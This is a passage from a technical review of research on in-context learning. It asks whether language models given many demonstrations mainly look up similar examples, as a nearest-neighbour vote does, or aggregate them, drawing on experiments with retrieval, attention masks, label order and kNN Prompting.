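The larger models clearly beat the vote. Qwen 3.5 27B got 45 images right that the vote got wrong, and missed only 7 that the vote got right. The small models did worse than the vote, which only counts labels already in the prompt. Size alone doesn't explain the results, because the 4B model beat its vote while the much larger IDEFICS had mostly failed to beat one. But the tasks and prompts also differ. Martvel and colleagues listed the possible labels, whereas IDEFICS had to generate them.

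The second dataset, from the Medetec wound database, is smaller and harder, with nine classes and 90 test images. The vote scored 46.7% and Qwen 3.5 27B scored 63.3%. Only the 27B and 9B Qwen models were significantly better than the vote.

The larger models still followed the retrieved labels closely, though they may also have learned something from the demonstrations that the vote missed. On the first dataset, 98% of the answers from Qwen 3.5 27B matched the label of at least one of the ten retrieved images. Therefore, of the 45 images that the model got right and the vote got wrong, at least 40 had the right label in the prompt, but other labels outvoted it. The model's kappa with the vote was 0.72, compared with about 0.57 if the two had the same accuracies but made independent errors.

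The model may treat the retrieved labels as a shortlist and pick from it using prior knowledge. It scored 58% without any demonstrations, and choosing among the few labels in the prompt is easier than choosing among ten. It may also compare the images more finely than CLIP does. It could be aggregating the examples too, but the result doesn't require that. Running the model with the retrieved labels but not their images would show how much of the result the shortlist explains.

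The vote was also not a particularly strong baseline on these data. Martvel and colleagues trained conventional image classifiers on the same pools, and the best reached 80.8% on the first dataset and 64.4% on Medetec. Qwen 3.5 27B beat the best classifier by about five points on the first dataset and fell a point short on Medetec. So a conventional classifier also had most of Qwen's lead over the vote on Medetec.

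The same study varied prompt size and pool size separately, and retrieval ICL gained more from a larger pool than from a larger prompt. Increasing the number of retrieved images in the prompt from two to ten raised accuracy by roughly five points on average, and going from ten to twenty added about half a point. With ten images in the prompt, enlarging the pool from 305 images to 1,219 raised Qwen 3.5 27B's accuracy from 76.9% to 86.0%. Its accuracy with random demonstrations rose only from 60.7% to 63.6%, because a larger pool doesn't make random examples more similar to the query.

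The model's score also depends on how the retriever measures similarity. In *TaskVICL*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-4B, another recent image-text model, on photographs of bird species. It scored 37.2% with no demonstrations and 28.3% with four random ones. With four retrieved ones, it scored between 65.4% and 80.9%, depending only on which standard image encoder retrieved them.

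Wang and colleagues then retrieved demonstrations using the model's internal states, recorded just before it answers. This gave an average of 81.4% over eight datasets, against 77.6% for the best standard image encoder. The internal states are apparently a better measure of similarity for these tasks than CLIP's embeddings, so a vote that used them would be a fairer baseline than a CLIP vote.

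## Intent and question classification with thousands of demonstrations

The experiments with retrieved texts and images put at most 32 demonstrations in a prompt. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, used up to 3,000. They concluded that a model given that many mainly looks up the relevant ones and gains little from working out a better boundary between the classes. If so, its learning curve should resemble that of a nearest-neighbour classifier. But they never ran a nearest-neighbour vote on their data, and some of their results are hard to reconcile with how such a vote would behave.

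### Accuracy on five text datasets

Three of the five datasets classify intents, meaning what a person wants from an automated service. In Banking-77, for example, a customer's question about how long a payment will be pending is labelled "pending card payment". NLU contains requests to a voice assistant. Clinic-150 covers ten subject areas and has an extra label for requests that fit none of its intents. The other two, TREC and TREC-fine, contain the same questions, sorted by the kind of answer they call for, such as a person or a place. TREC has 6 broad classes, and TREC-fine has 50 narrow ones.

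Most of the experiments used Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with a context window of about 4,000 tokens, and two versions that other groups had adapted to windows of 32,000 and 80,000 tokens. Bertsch and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. A demonstration takes 20 to 30 tokens, so even the original Llama-2 has room for 100 to 162 of them, depending on the dataset.

The experiments used constrained decoding, which blocks every output except the valid labels. Accuracy with random demonstrations is averaged over ten draws to even out lucky and unlucky choices. But each dataset had only 250 test queries, so an accuracy near 90% still has a margin of error of almost four points.

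The table shows the best accuracy, in per cent, that two of the models reached at any prompt size. "4k" is the original Llama-2 and "80k" is the version with the longest context window. A search program chose the retrieved demonstrations from the whole pool.

| Dataset | Labels | Pool size | 4k, random | 80k, random | 4k, retrieved | 80k, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 5,452 | 82.3 | 90.0 | 90.8 | 94.3 |
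| TREC-fine | 50 | 5,452 | 61.4 | 77.2 | 78.8 | 83.9 |
| NLU | 68 | 19,286 | 76.9 | 87.5 | 90.0 | 89.6 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 10,003 | 56.4 | 88.1 | 93.2 | 94.0 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 15,250 | 60.9 | 89.3 | 87.6 | 93.8 |

Increasing the total number of random demonstrations from 10 to 1,000 raised the 80k model's accuracy by 36.8 points on average. Accuracy generally took more demonstrations to level off on datasets with more labels. The 80k model came within 5% of its best accuracy with 75 demonstrations on TREC, 500 on TREC-fine and NLU, 750 on Banking-77 and 1,000 on Clinic-150.

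To check whether the number of labels causes this, Bertsch and colleagues removed a random half of the labels and measured again. The levelling-off point fell from 50% of the 80k model's window to 23% on Clinic-150, and from 43% to 29% on Banking-77. On TREC-fine and NLU it rose slightly. So the number of labels matters on the datasets with the most labels, but other factors matter too.

### The missing vote

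Neither the paper nor its appendices report a kNN vote on these datasets. We therefore don't know whether the model was more accurate than a vote over the same demonstrations, or whether it gained more from additional ones. A vote would certainly have improved a great deal too, because it can only return labels that are in the prompt. If C classes are equally common, the share of queries whose class appears at least once among n random demonstrations is

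1 − (1 − 1/C)ⁿ

This is the highest accuracy that any vote could reach.

| Random demonstrations in total | Banking-77 | Clinic-150 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 6% |
| 100 | 73% | 49% |
| 500 | 99.9% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99.9% |

The model improves greatly between 10 and 1,000 demonstrations, but over the same range a nearest-neighbour vote goes from missing most classes to covering all of them. A large gain over this range is therefore not evidence of aggregation.

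The ceiling shows that the model wasn't only voting when it had few demonstrations. Bertsch and colleagues report gains of at most 50.8 points between 10 and 1,000 demonstrations. The 80k model reached about 85% on Clinic-150 with 1,000, so it must have scored at least 34% with ten, when a vote could have scored only about 6%. The labels' meaningful names probably explain the difference. Constrained decoding limited the model to 151 phrases such as "improve credit score", and a language model can often match a request to such a phrase without an example.

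Class coverage also can't explain the whole curve. On Clinic-150, 500 random demonstrations would include about 96% of the classes, but the model was still improving noticeably. On TREC, 20 demonstrations would usually include nearly all six classes, but the model's performance didn't level off until 75. The later gains could come from closer matches, which would also help a nearest-neighbour vote, or from aggregating demonstrations into better class boundaries. Running a vote over the same random demonstrations at each prompt size would help separate these explanations, and would take very little compute compared with running the language models.

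### Retrieved and random demonstrations

Bertsch and colleagues retrieved demonstrations mainly with BM25, a search method that scores texts by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. On Banking-77, retrieval raised accuracy by 51.5 points with one demonstration in the prompt but only 4.9 points with 1,500. A second retriever, which compares texts with a neural network, did better than BM25 on some datasets and worse on others when prompts were short, but the two performed nearly identically when prompts were long.

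The model would produce this pattern if it looked up similar demonstrations in its prompt. A single random demonstration on Banking-77 has about a 1 in 77 chance of having the right label. A set of 1,500 random demonstrations includes about 19 from each class, and some of those will resemble the query. The model can then use similar examples without a search program to select them. However, the gap between retrieved and random demonstrations must shrink under almost any explanation, because both prompts contain the same demonstrations once they are as large as the pool.

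Retrieval ICL kept improving slightly even after BM25 had run out of demonstrations that shared any word with the query and the program was filling the prompt at random. This fits lookup less well. The random demonstrations may have helped the model to place a boundary, but some of them were probably relevant texts in different words, which BM25 can't recognise. The extra demonstrations didn't always help. The 4k model's accuracy on TREC with retrieval peaked at 90.8% and then fell to 85.6% with a full window.

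In support of the lookup account, Bertsch and colleagues say that short retrieved prompts come close to very long prompts but never exceed them. Their own results contradict this if "very long prompts" means prompts of randomly chosen demonstrations. On Banking-77, the 4k model reached 93.2% with at most 100 retrieved demonstrations, while the 80k model reached 88.1% with up to 1,750 random ones. The short retrieved prompts were also ahead on TREC, TREC-fine and NLU, and behind only on Clinic-150. If "very long prompts" means retrieved ones, the claim holds except on NLU, where the short prompts led by 0.4 points, or one test query.

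The correction strengthens the case for lookup, since a hundred similar demonstrations usually helped more than a couple of thousand random ones. But part of retrieval's advantage comes from having more data, because the search program chose from all 10,003 labelled texts in Banking-77, while the model with random demonstrations had access to at most 1,750.

A later experiment by some of the same researchers removes this difference. In *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B either a fixed random set of 2,400 to 3,450 demonstrations or only the 30% of that set that BM25 ranked highest for each query.

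| Dataset | All demonstrations | Highest-ranked 30% | Fine-tuned on the same set |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| TREC-fine | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| NLU | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Banking-77 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Clinic-150 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.74 |

Retrieval no longer has an advantage when the pools are equal. Removing the least similar 70% of the demonstrations makes no measurable difference, as one would expect if the model were looking up similar ones. However, the remaining 30% on Banking-77 is still 720 demonstrations, an average of more than nine per class, which is enough for many methods of aggregation. A stricter test would remove the most similar demonstrations and measure how well the model performs with the rest.

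The last column of the table compares ICL with fine-tuning, which certainly aggregates. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights until it classifies the training examples correctly, so every example influences the final boundary. With the same examples, ICL was ahead by up to 18 points. Bertsch and colleagues similarly found that ICL usually beat LoRA, a parameter-efficient form of fine-tuning, when examples were few. On most datasets, full fine-tuning on far more examples than fit in the prompt performed best. These results suggest that ICL needs fewer examples than fine-tuning, but a good nearest-neighbour classifier might also need fewer.

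### Cutting the connections between demonstrations

To find out whether a model builds up a rule as it processes its demonstrations, Bertsch and colleagues removed most of the attention connections between demonstrations and measured how much accuracy fell. Normally, the model's representation of each demonstration draws on all the earlier ones, so the representation of the thousandth could in principle contain a rule inferred from the first 999.

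They divided the k demonstrations in the prompt into blocks of b and masked attention between blocks, so that a demonstration could attend directly only to earlier text in its own block, the two blocks just before it and the first block of the prompt. The first block has to stay visible because many models put a large share of their attention on the start of the prompt whatever it contains (an "attention sink"), and work badly when they can't. The query could still attend to every demonstration. With blocks of 50, each demonstration could attend directly to at most 4 × 50 − 1 = 199 others.

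A longer prompt gives the query more demonstrations to attend to and also gives the later demonstrations more context of their own. The mask separates these two effects. Changing b with k fixed varies only the demonstrations' context, while changing k with b fixed mainly varies the number of demonstrations available to the query.

With k fixed on Banking-77, blocks of 50 demonstrations were enough for the 32k model to recover 95% of its normal accuracy. With b fixed at ten or more, adding blocks raised accuracy sharply, even though each demonstration still had only local context. Bertsch and colleagues infer that long prompts help because the query can attend to a larger number of relevant demonstrations, and that attention between distant demonstrations contributes little. In the final version of the paper (2025), they conclude that ICL may not need long-range attention among the demonstrations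 at all.

The next table compares different masks at a block size of 50. The first column of results is from Bertsch and colleagues, who used the 80k model and 500 demonstrations from Banking-77. The second is from Xiao and colleagues, who used the 32k model and 800 to 1,150 demonstrations, and is an average over all five datasets.

| What each demonstration can draw on | Banking-77 | Five datasets |
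|---|---|---|
| All earlier demonstrations | 80.0% | 84% |
| First block, two previous blocks, own block | 77.5% | 82% |
| First block, one previous block, own block | 75.1% | not tested |
| First block, own block | 62.2% | 27% |
| One previous block, own block | 51.2% | not tested |
| Own block only | 18.7% | 9% |

The mask from the main experiment lowers the score by only two or three points in both cases, so the model doesn't seem to depend on direct connections between distant demonstrations. This doesn't imply that the model is only looking up similar demonstrations, for three reasons.

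On Banking-77, 199 demonstrations include two or three from each class, so a demonstration's representation could already reflect how its class differs from the others.

Second, the mask still lets information pass between distant demonstrations, but it takes more layers to get there. Information can move forward two blocks in each layer. A prompt of 800 demonstrations has 16 blocks of 50, so eight layers are enough to connect the beginning to the end, and Llama-2-7B has 32. Nobody trained the model to relay information this way, and it may not do so, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

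Third, a model could aggregate at the query, where the mask has no effect. For example, a classifier could average the examples of each class and give the query the label of the closest average. It would use every example, including those that don't resemble the query, and could place a boundary quite differently from a nearest-neighbour vote. But it wouldn't need to compare examples with each other before the query arrives, so the mask would do little harm to a model that worked this way. The experiment therefore tests for only one kind of aggregation, the kind that happens while the model encodes its demonstrations.

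Accuracy on Banking-77 fell almost to zero with blocks of fewer than ten demonstrations. A model that worked like kNN should manage even if no demonstration could draw on any other, because a kNN vote treats each labelled example separately. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that demonstrations need some context before their representations become informative. For instance, a model might need several examples to identify which part of the text is the label.

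The mask itself may also be hurting the models, which never encountered such masks in training. With very small blocks, accuracy was lower with many blocks than with one, so the additional demonstrations did harm. A model could have ignored them if they were merely uninformative. The table also shows how badly the models can react to the mask: giving each block access to the start of the prompt raised accuracy on Banking-77 from 19% to 62%, even though this added the same 50 demonstrations to every block. The failure of small blocks is therefore evidence against a literal kNN, but not strong evidence.

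### Order and label sorting

Changing the order of the demonstrations avoids this problem, because attention works as usual. Order doesn't affect a kNN vote, but it sometimes changed the models' answers, although less often in longer prompts. Bertsch and colleagues found that shuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed fewer than half as many answers as shuffling ten. Shuffling retrieved demonstrations made no significant difference to accuracy, so the benefit of retrieval here didn't depend on putting the most similar demonstration last.

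More recent models show the same stability on classification. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried five random orders of up to 128 demonstrations and found that accuracy varied little. But on mathematics problems with worked solutions, the variation grew as they added demonstrations.

Sorting by label has a far larger effect than shuffling. Bertsch and colleagues grouped the demonstrations by label and tested the 32k model on Clinic-150. The effect was small in short prompts but grew with prompt size. With 1,169 demonstrations, sorting lowered accuracy by 25.7 points, from about 84% to 59%. Sorting changes only the order of the examples, so it would not have reduced the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour vote.

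Bertsch and colleagues' explanation is that each demonstration benefits from having examples with other labels nearby. In the sorted prompt, each label has about eight demonstrations in a row, so the examples closest to a demonstration mostly share its label. This would also fit the block experiment, where local context was enough as long as the order was random.

Position could also be part of the explanation. In a random order, most classes have at least one demonstration fairly near the end of a long prompt, but in a sorted order, some classes appear only near the beginning. A model that gives more weight to later text would neglect those classes. It could still be voting, with weights that depend on position as well as similarity.

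Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LongICLBench*, found some support for both explanations. They grouped demonstrations by label on TacRED, where the task is to name the relation between two people, places or organisations in a sentence. They used three demonstrations for each of 41 relations.

| Model | Random order | Grouped by label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 79.5 | 59.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.6 | 57.3 |
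| Mistral-7B | 51.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 45.2 | 33.0 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 38.9 | 35.6 |

The scores are F1, which combines the share of given answers that are correct with the share of true relations found. After grouping, Mistral-7B mostly handled only the labels at the end of the prompt, as the position explanation predicts. But Li and colleagues report that the score drops for GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not depend on where a label appeared, so recency alone can't explain them.

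The sorting results rule out a literal kNN vote, which doesn't depend on the order of the examples. They don't favour aggregation over lookup, because most aggregation methods, including the class averages described above, also ignore order. One exception is a classifier that is updated slightly after each example. Sorting examples by label is known to hurt such a classifier, because it partly unlearns the earlier classes while training on the later ones. A model that worked similarly would be aggregating, but Bertsch and colleagues' results provide no direct evidence of this.

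### Learning which labels exist

A model given an unfamiliar set of labels also has to learn which answers are possible. Constrained decoding removes this need by blocking any output that isn't one of the labels. Bertsch and colleagues could not use it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet because they had only limited access, and they left it out for Llama 3.1 405B because of the cost. They gave both models 50 to 3,000 demonstrations from Clinic-150 and ran each prompt size once.

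Accuracy rose and then levelled off early, while the number of invalid labels kept falling. Part of the initial gain therefore came from learning the list of labels. With 50 random demonstrations, a prompt contains only about 43 of the 151 labels, and the model must guess the exact wording of the rest. A nearest-neighbour vote is more limited still, because it can only return labels that appear in the demonstrations.

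If invalid answers become rarer in the later part of the curve while accuracy stays the same, the number of valid but wrong answers must be rising. Knowing the list of labels evidently didn't help much with the queries the model still got wrong. Some of those queries may be ambiguous. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that strong models may gain little beyond about 1,000 demonstrations on tasks as simple as intent classification.

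Learning the list of valid labels can't account for all the smaller models' gains, since they improved by 36.8 points on average even with constrained decoding. Without it, accuracy was lower but the trends were similar. Chung and colleagues also removed the need to learn the labels, by listing them all in their prompts for TREC-fine, NLU and Banking-77. Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models still improved steadily with up to 128 demonstrations, but the published curves are rescaled to a common range, so they don't show by how much. And 128 demonstrations are fewer than two per class on Banking-77, so even a nearest-neighbour vote would still improve as added demonstrations covered new classes.

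Meaningful label names make comparisons with a nearest-neighbour vote harder to interpret, because only the model can use them. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests for models with long context windows, uses the same five datasets but replaces every label name with a number. "Location" might become 3, and the model can learn this only from the demonstrations. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) also uses numbered labels, to test whether models still use their demonstrations when most attention connections are missing.

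A nearest-neighbour vote would score the same whether the labels were numbers or names. Numbered labels would therefore make the comparison fairer, because neither method would start with information about what the labels mean.

### Tasks where more demonstrations did not help

Early models with long context windows often failed to benefit from them. Li and colleagues tested 15 models on six datasets, with one to five demonstrations per class. On Banking-77, GPT-4-turbo improved from 73.5% to 84.4%, whereas Claude 3 Opus fell from 60.0% to 26.0%. The hardest dataset was Discovery, where the model sees two sentences and must choose the connecting word or phrase from 174 options. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 14% with one demonstration per class and 2.8% with five. No other model exceeded 3%, and most scored zero.

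Lookup should do badly on Discovery, because two pairs of sentences joined by the same connecting word may have nothing else in common. The task is still learnable, since BERT, a much smaller language model from 2018, scored 87% after fine-tuning. However, the dataset offers well over a million training examples, and the prompts held at most 870. A model could have found a regularity by aggregating examples, but the models of early 2024 didn't find it in their prompts. This is weak evidence about how they learn in general because, as Bertsch and colleagues point out, their performance was near zero at every prompt size, so they may have been unable to do the task at all.

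More demonstrations can also be unnecessary when a model already knows the task. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) compares 128 with 1,024 demonstrations for Qwen2.5-72B. With more demonstrations, accuracy fell somewhat on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. It rose substantially on two tasks with open-ended answers, such as translating a request into a short program. MNLI has only three labels, so 128 demonstrations already cover them many times.

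These experiments with a thousand or more demonstrations all used models from 2023 or 2024, so current models may have different curves. Some newer models have flat curves on other data. For example, *MachineLearningLM* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini gained less than five points on tabular data when the number of demonstrations rose from 8 to 512.

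## When the training set is larger than the prompt

Some training sets are too large even for a prompt with thousands of demonstrations, and long prompts take a lot of compute. There are two common ways to use the labelled examples that don't fit. One is to keep them outside the prompt and let those nearest to the query vote on its label, using the language model only to measure similarity. The other is to retrieve the examples most similar to each query and put only those in the prompt. Voting was usually more accurate than the model's own answers, though the models tested were old and the vote often had more data. With retrieved examples in the prompt, newer models did better than copying the nearest example's label.

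### Voting outside the prompt

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *kNN Prompting*, divided the training data into demonstrations, which go into the prompt, and anchors, which stay outside it. Their method has four steps:

1. Give the model a prompt that contains the demonstrations and the input of anchor i, without its label. Record the probability pᵢ(v) that the model assigns to every possible next token v, and store these probabilities with the anchor's correct label yᵢ.
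2. Replace the anchor with the query and record the probabilities p(v) in the same way.
3. Compare the query with each anchor by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.
4. Give the query the commonest label among the three anchors with the smallest divergence.

The formula for the divergence is

D(p ‖ pᵢ) = Σᵥ p(v) log(p(v) / pᵢ(v))

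The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. It grows fastest when a token is probable for the query but improbable for the anchor. The method is ordinary kNN with k = 3, except that the embedding of a text is the model's prediction of what comes after it.

A made-up example with a three-word vocabulary shows how the vote can correct the model. The task is to label reviews as positive or negative.

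| Text | "positive" | "negative" | "dull" | Correct label | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | ? | |
| Anchor A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | negative | 0.047 |
| Anchor B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | negative | 0.052 |
| Anchor C | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | positive | 0.161 |
| Anchor D | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | positive | 0.233 |

For anchor A, the divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.6) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.3) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.1) = −0.091 + 0 + 0.139, or about 0.047. Ordinary ICL picks the most probable label, which is "positive" for the query and for all four anchors. The nearest three anchors are A, B and C, so the vote is two to one for "negative". The model's bias toward the word "positive" does not distort this result because it affects the query and the anchors alike.

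Xu and colleagues give an example from DBpedia, where the task is to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. The model labelled an entry about a novelist "book" instead of "artist". The nearest anchors were also entries about novelists. The model would have labelled some of those "book" too, but the vote used their stored labels, which were correct. The model's output evidently contained enough information to group novelists together, even though its answer was wrong.

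### Equal numbers of examples

Most of the analysis used GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a context window of 1,024 tokens. The table shows the model's average accuracy, in per cent, on six datasets: film reviews (SST-2 and MR), product reviews (CR), short positive or negative phrases (MPQA), subjective or objective sentences (SUBJ) and question types (TREC). kNN Prompting put one example per class in the prompt and used the rest as anchors.

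| Labelled examples per class | ICL | Noisy Channel | kNN Prompting | kNN Prompting, label words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.2 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 64.7 |
| 4 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 72.1 | 71.0 |
| 8 | 63.3 | 70.1 | 77.1 | 72.9 |
| 16 | 68.0 | 72.4 | 78.8 | 73.7 |
| 32 | 66.2 | 71.1 | 79.6 | 72.4 |

Noisy Channel is an earlier way to reduce the model's bias towards certain labels. It scores each label by how probable the text is given that label, rather than how probable the label is given the text.

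With eight examples per class, everything fits in the prompt, and kNN Prompting is still 14 points ahead of ICL. Results for larger training sets are harder to interpret because Xu and colleagues had to truncate the ICL prompts. At 16 examples per class, they did this on four of the six datasets, and at 32, on five. ICL's flat curve over this range is therefore at least partly due to the limited context window.

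MPQA, whose phrases average about ten tokens each, is the only dataset whose training examples all still fit in the prompt at 32 per class. Contrary to the general result, ICL did better on it than kNN Prompting, scoring 77.4% against 69.3%, and was also ahead at every smaller size. Both scores varied by about eight points between random draws, so this is weak evidence about any one size.

Much of kNN Prompting's lead over ICL probably comes from how badly GPT-2 XL turns its predictions into answers. With eight demonstrations per class, ICL scored 57.8% on SST-2, where guessing would score about 50%. Xu and colleagues also tried 1,000 prompts per dataset and kept the best result. On MR, the best prompt scored 88.7%, compared with 72.2% for ICL on average and 84.4% for kNN Prompting with 1,024 examples per class. The best prompt beat kNN Prompting on four of the six datasets.

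Keeping the best of 1,000 results overstates what a user could achieve, but it shows that a short prompt can be enough for GPT-2 XL to do these tasks well. The vote may lead mostly because it is a more reliable way to read the model's output. If so, its lead is weak evidence that lookup learns more from examples than ICL does.

### What the vote compares

The last column of the table shows how much the results depend on the representation. In this variant, the vote compares only the probabilities of the label words, such as "positive" and "negative", and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. The model, the examples and the voting rule stay the same, but with 32 examples per class the average falls from 79.6% to 72.4%, only slightly above Noisy Channel.

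Going from 8 to 32 examples per class also adds 2.5 points with the full vocabulary but nothing with the label words alone. On SUBJ, accuracy with 32 examples per class is 83.2% with the full vocabulary and 65.9% with the label words, perhaps because GPT-2 XL doesn't closely associate the words "subjective" and "objective" with the sentences they describe. A flat nearest-neighbour curve can therefore result from a poor representation, even if the additional examples contain more information.

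Xu and colleagues also tried matching examples by the ordinary distance between the model's last hidden states, the lists of numbers from which it computes its next-token probabilities. With 32 examples per class, this averaged 75.4% over their ten datasets, compared with 77.0% for the KL method.

Other researchers reran kNN Prompting on GPT-2 XL, OPT-2.7B, three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B. In *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024), they compared it with a method called Hidden Calibration, which averages the hidden states of each class and gives the query the label of the closest average:

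h̄_c = the average of hᵢ over the labelled examples with label c

ŷ = the label c with the smallest ‖h − h̄_c‖

Here h is the hidden state for the query and hᵢ is the hidden state for example i. When every method had 16 labelled examples per class, Hidden Calibration performed better than kNN Prompting and the other baselines on all six models, averaged over ten datasets. It improved on the strongest baseline by roughly 20%.

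Class averages are a simple form of aggregation, but this result doesn't show that aggregation beats a vote, since Hidden Calibration also changes the representation. The same averaging worked less well on output probabilities, so at least some of the gain comes from using hidden states. Xu and colleagues had found output probabilities slightly better than hidden states, but with a three-neighbour vote and an older model.

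Xu and colleagues also tried class averages for cases where one class is very rare and the vote includes too many neighbours from the common class. Averaging the anchors of each class solved this problem and didn't reduce accuracy when the classes were equally common. On these datasets, a vote among neighbours and a boundary between class averages seem to give much the same answers, as they would if each class formed a compact cluster. We therefore can't learn much from tasks of this kind about which of the two methods a language model uses internally.

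More fundamentally, kNN Prompting is a poor baseline for ICL because its stored predictions come from a model that has already processed demonstrations, so the vote includes whatever the model learned from them. A cleaner baseline would take its representations from a model given no demonstrations, or from a separate encoder. The demonstrations may not contribute much, though. When Xu and colleagues varied how they divided a small set of examples between anchors and demonstrations, the number of anchors affected accuracy more.

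### Up to 1,024 examples per class

Anchors don't take up space in the prompt, so their number can keep growing. Xu and colleagues filled the prompt with demonstrations and used all remaining examples as anchors, for a combined total of up to 1,024 labelled examples per class. The abstract describes the range from 2 to 1,024 as "10 orders of magnitude", but these are powers of two, and the 512-fold increase is less than three orders of magnitude in the usual sense.

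The table shows average accuracy on ten datasets. The "ICL ensemble" divides 128 examples per class among several prompts, runs the model on each and combines the answers.

| Model | ICL, one prompt | ICL ensemble, 128 per class | kNN Prompting, 128 per class | kNN Prompting, 1,024 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.8B | 62.8 | 63.7 | 79.7 | 81.6 |
| GPT-2, 1.5B | 68.3 | 69.2 | 80.1 | 82.0 |
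| OPT, 2.7B | 77.3 | 79.6 | 82.3 | 83.6 |
| OPT, 6B | 77.2 | 78.5 | 82.7 | 83.8 |
| OPT, 13B | 77.7 | 79.6 | 84.9 | 85.9 |
| OPT, 30B | 80.2 | 82.5 | 85.4 | 86.0 |

The scores in the ICL column cannot improve with more data because the context window was already full. The window held 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 2,048 for OPT, a family of open models from Meta. GPT-2's window fit 8 questions per class on TREC, 2 news stories per class on AG News and 1 entry per class on DBpedia. kNN Prompting with 1,024 examples per class therefore had over a hundred times as much data as ICL on some datasets.

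The ensemble makes the comparison fairer, because all 128 examples per class reach the model. For the largest model, it reduces kNN Prompting's lead from 5.2 points to 2.9, and on TREC the ensemble scores higher, at 82.0% to 79.8%. The ensemble is still at a disadvantage, since the model can't combine demonstrations from different prompts. For the two GPT-2 models, the ensemble adds only about a point, so lack of data is not their main problem.

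The learning curves for kNN Prompting plot performance against pool size. As the pool grows, the prompt stays the same, but the nearest anchors get closer to the query. If N examples are spread evenly over a space of d dimensions, the typical distance to the nearest one shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). With ten dimensions, 32 times as many examples bring the nearest one only about 29% closer. This may help explain why going from 32 to 1,024 examples per class adds only 5.0 points for GPT-2 XL and 2.5 for OPT 30B.

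More anchors help mainly on some datasets. For OPT 30B, kNN Prompting with 1,024 examples per class beats a single ICL prompt by 14.5 points on TREC, 13.1 on AG News and 10.4 on SUBJ. On MR, both score 93.4%. With the 6B model, ICL scores 92.0% on the CR product reviews using the 16 or so demonstrations per class that fit in the model's context window, while kNN Prompting scores 88.3% with 1,024. The OPT models probably learned to recognise opinions in pretraining, so a few demonstrations are enough to identify the task.

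On RTE, where the task is to decide whether one text follows from another, kNN Prompting hardly improves on guessing. With 1,024 examples per class, GPT-2 XL scores 53.3%, compared with 53.0% for ICL and about 50% for chance. OPT 30B reaches 61.0%, slightly below its ICL score of 61.6%. If the model's output doesn't reflect whether the second text follows from the first, closer anchors are no more likely to have the right label than distant ones.

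Testing newer models could settle whether ICL would catch up if given the same data. Based on the average text lengths that Xu and colleagues report, 1,024 demonstrations per class would take about 39,000 tokens on SST-2, 108,000 on TREC and just over a million on DBpedia. Some current context windows can hold all of these, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of kNN Prompting with a long prompt containing the same examples. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* reran kNN Prompting on newer models, but tested ordinary ICL with at most four demonstrations per class to limit computation.

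### Putting the neighbours in the prompt

Retrieval ICL also gives the model access to a large pool, although only a few examples reach it for each query. *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (2021), an early test, found that with 64 retrieved demonstrations in the prompt, GPT-3 answered more questions correctly as the pool grew. The paper attributes this to a larger pool being more likely to contain an example relevant to the question. Because prompt size didn't change, the improvement reflects only better retrieval.

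Xu and colleagues compared retrieval ICL with kNN Prompting on the same pools. For retrieval ICL, they filled GPT-2 XL's prompt with the examples that Sentence-BERT ranked as most similar. As the pool grew from 32 to 1,024 examples per class, average accuracy on ten datasets rose from 66.8% to 73.1% for retrieval ICL and from 77.0% to 82.0% for kNN Prompting. Retrieval ICL gained slightly more from the larger pool, although Xu and colleagues describe its benefit as marginal. kNN Prompting was more accurate at both pool sizes.

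About three quarters of the nine-point gap between kNN Prompting and retrieval ICL at 1,024 examples per class comes from the three review datasets. On CR, retrieval ICL scored 58.1%, below GPT-2 XL's 66.2% with random demonstrations. On AG News, it scored 90.0%, just above kNN Prompting's 89.1%. The gap therefore seems to reflect GPT-2 XL's difficulties with sentiment labels more than a general weakness of retrieved demonstrations.

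Stronger models give a different result. *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels* (Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau, 2023) tested the OPT and LLaMA models on Banking-77, Clinic-150 and HWU64, a version of the voice-assistant data with 64 intents. The pool held 5 or 10 examples per class, and Sentence-BERT retrieved the most similar examples for each query, usually 20. The model was not restricted to the valid labels when it wrote its answer, so Sentence-BERT then matched the answer to the closest one.

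This experiment included a nearest-neighbour baseline, unlike the experiments on these datasets with thousands of demonstrations. The baseline uses the same encoder to find the most similar example in the same pool, then copies its label. The table shows accuracy with 5 and 10 examples per class in the pool.

| Method | Banking-77 | HWU64 | Clinic-150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (k = 1) | 78.4 → 85.4 | 69.9 → 75.5 | 82.5 → 84.8 |
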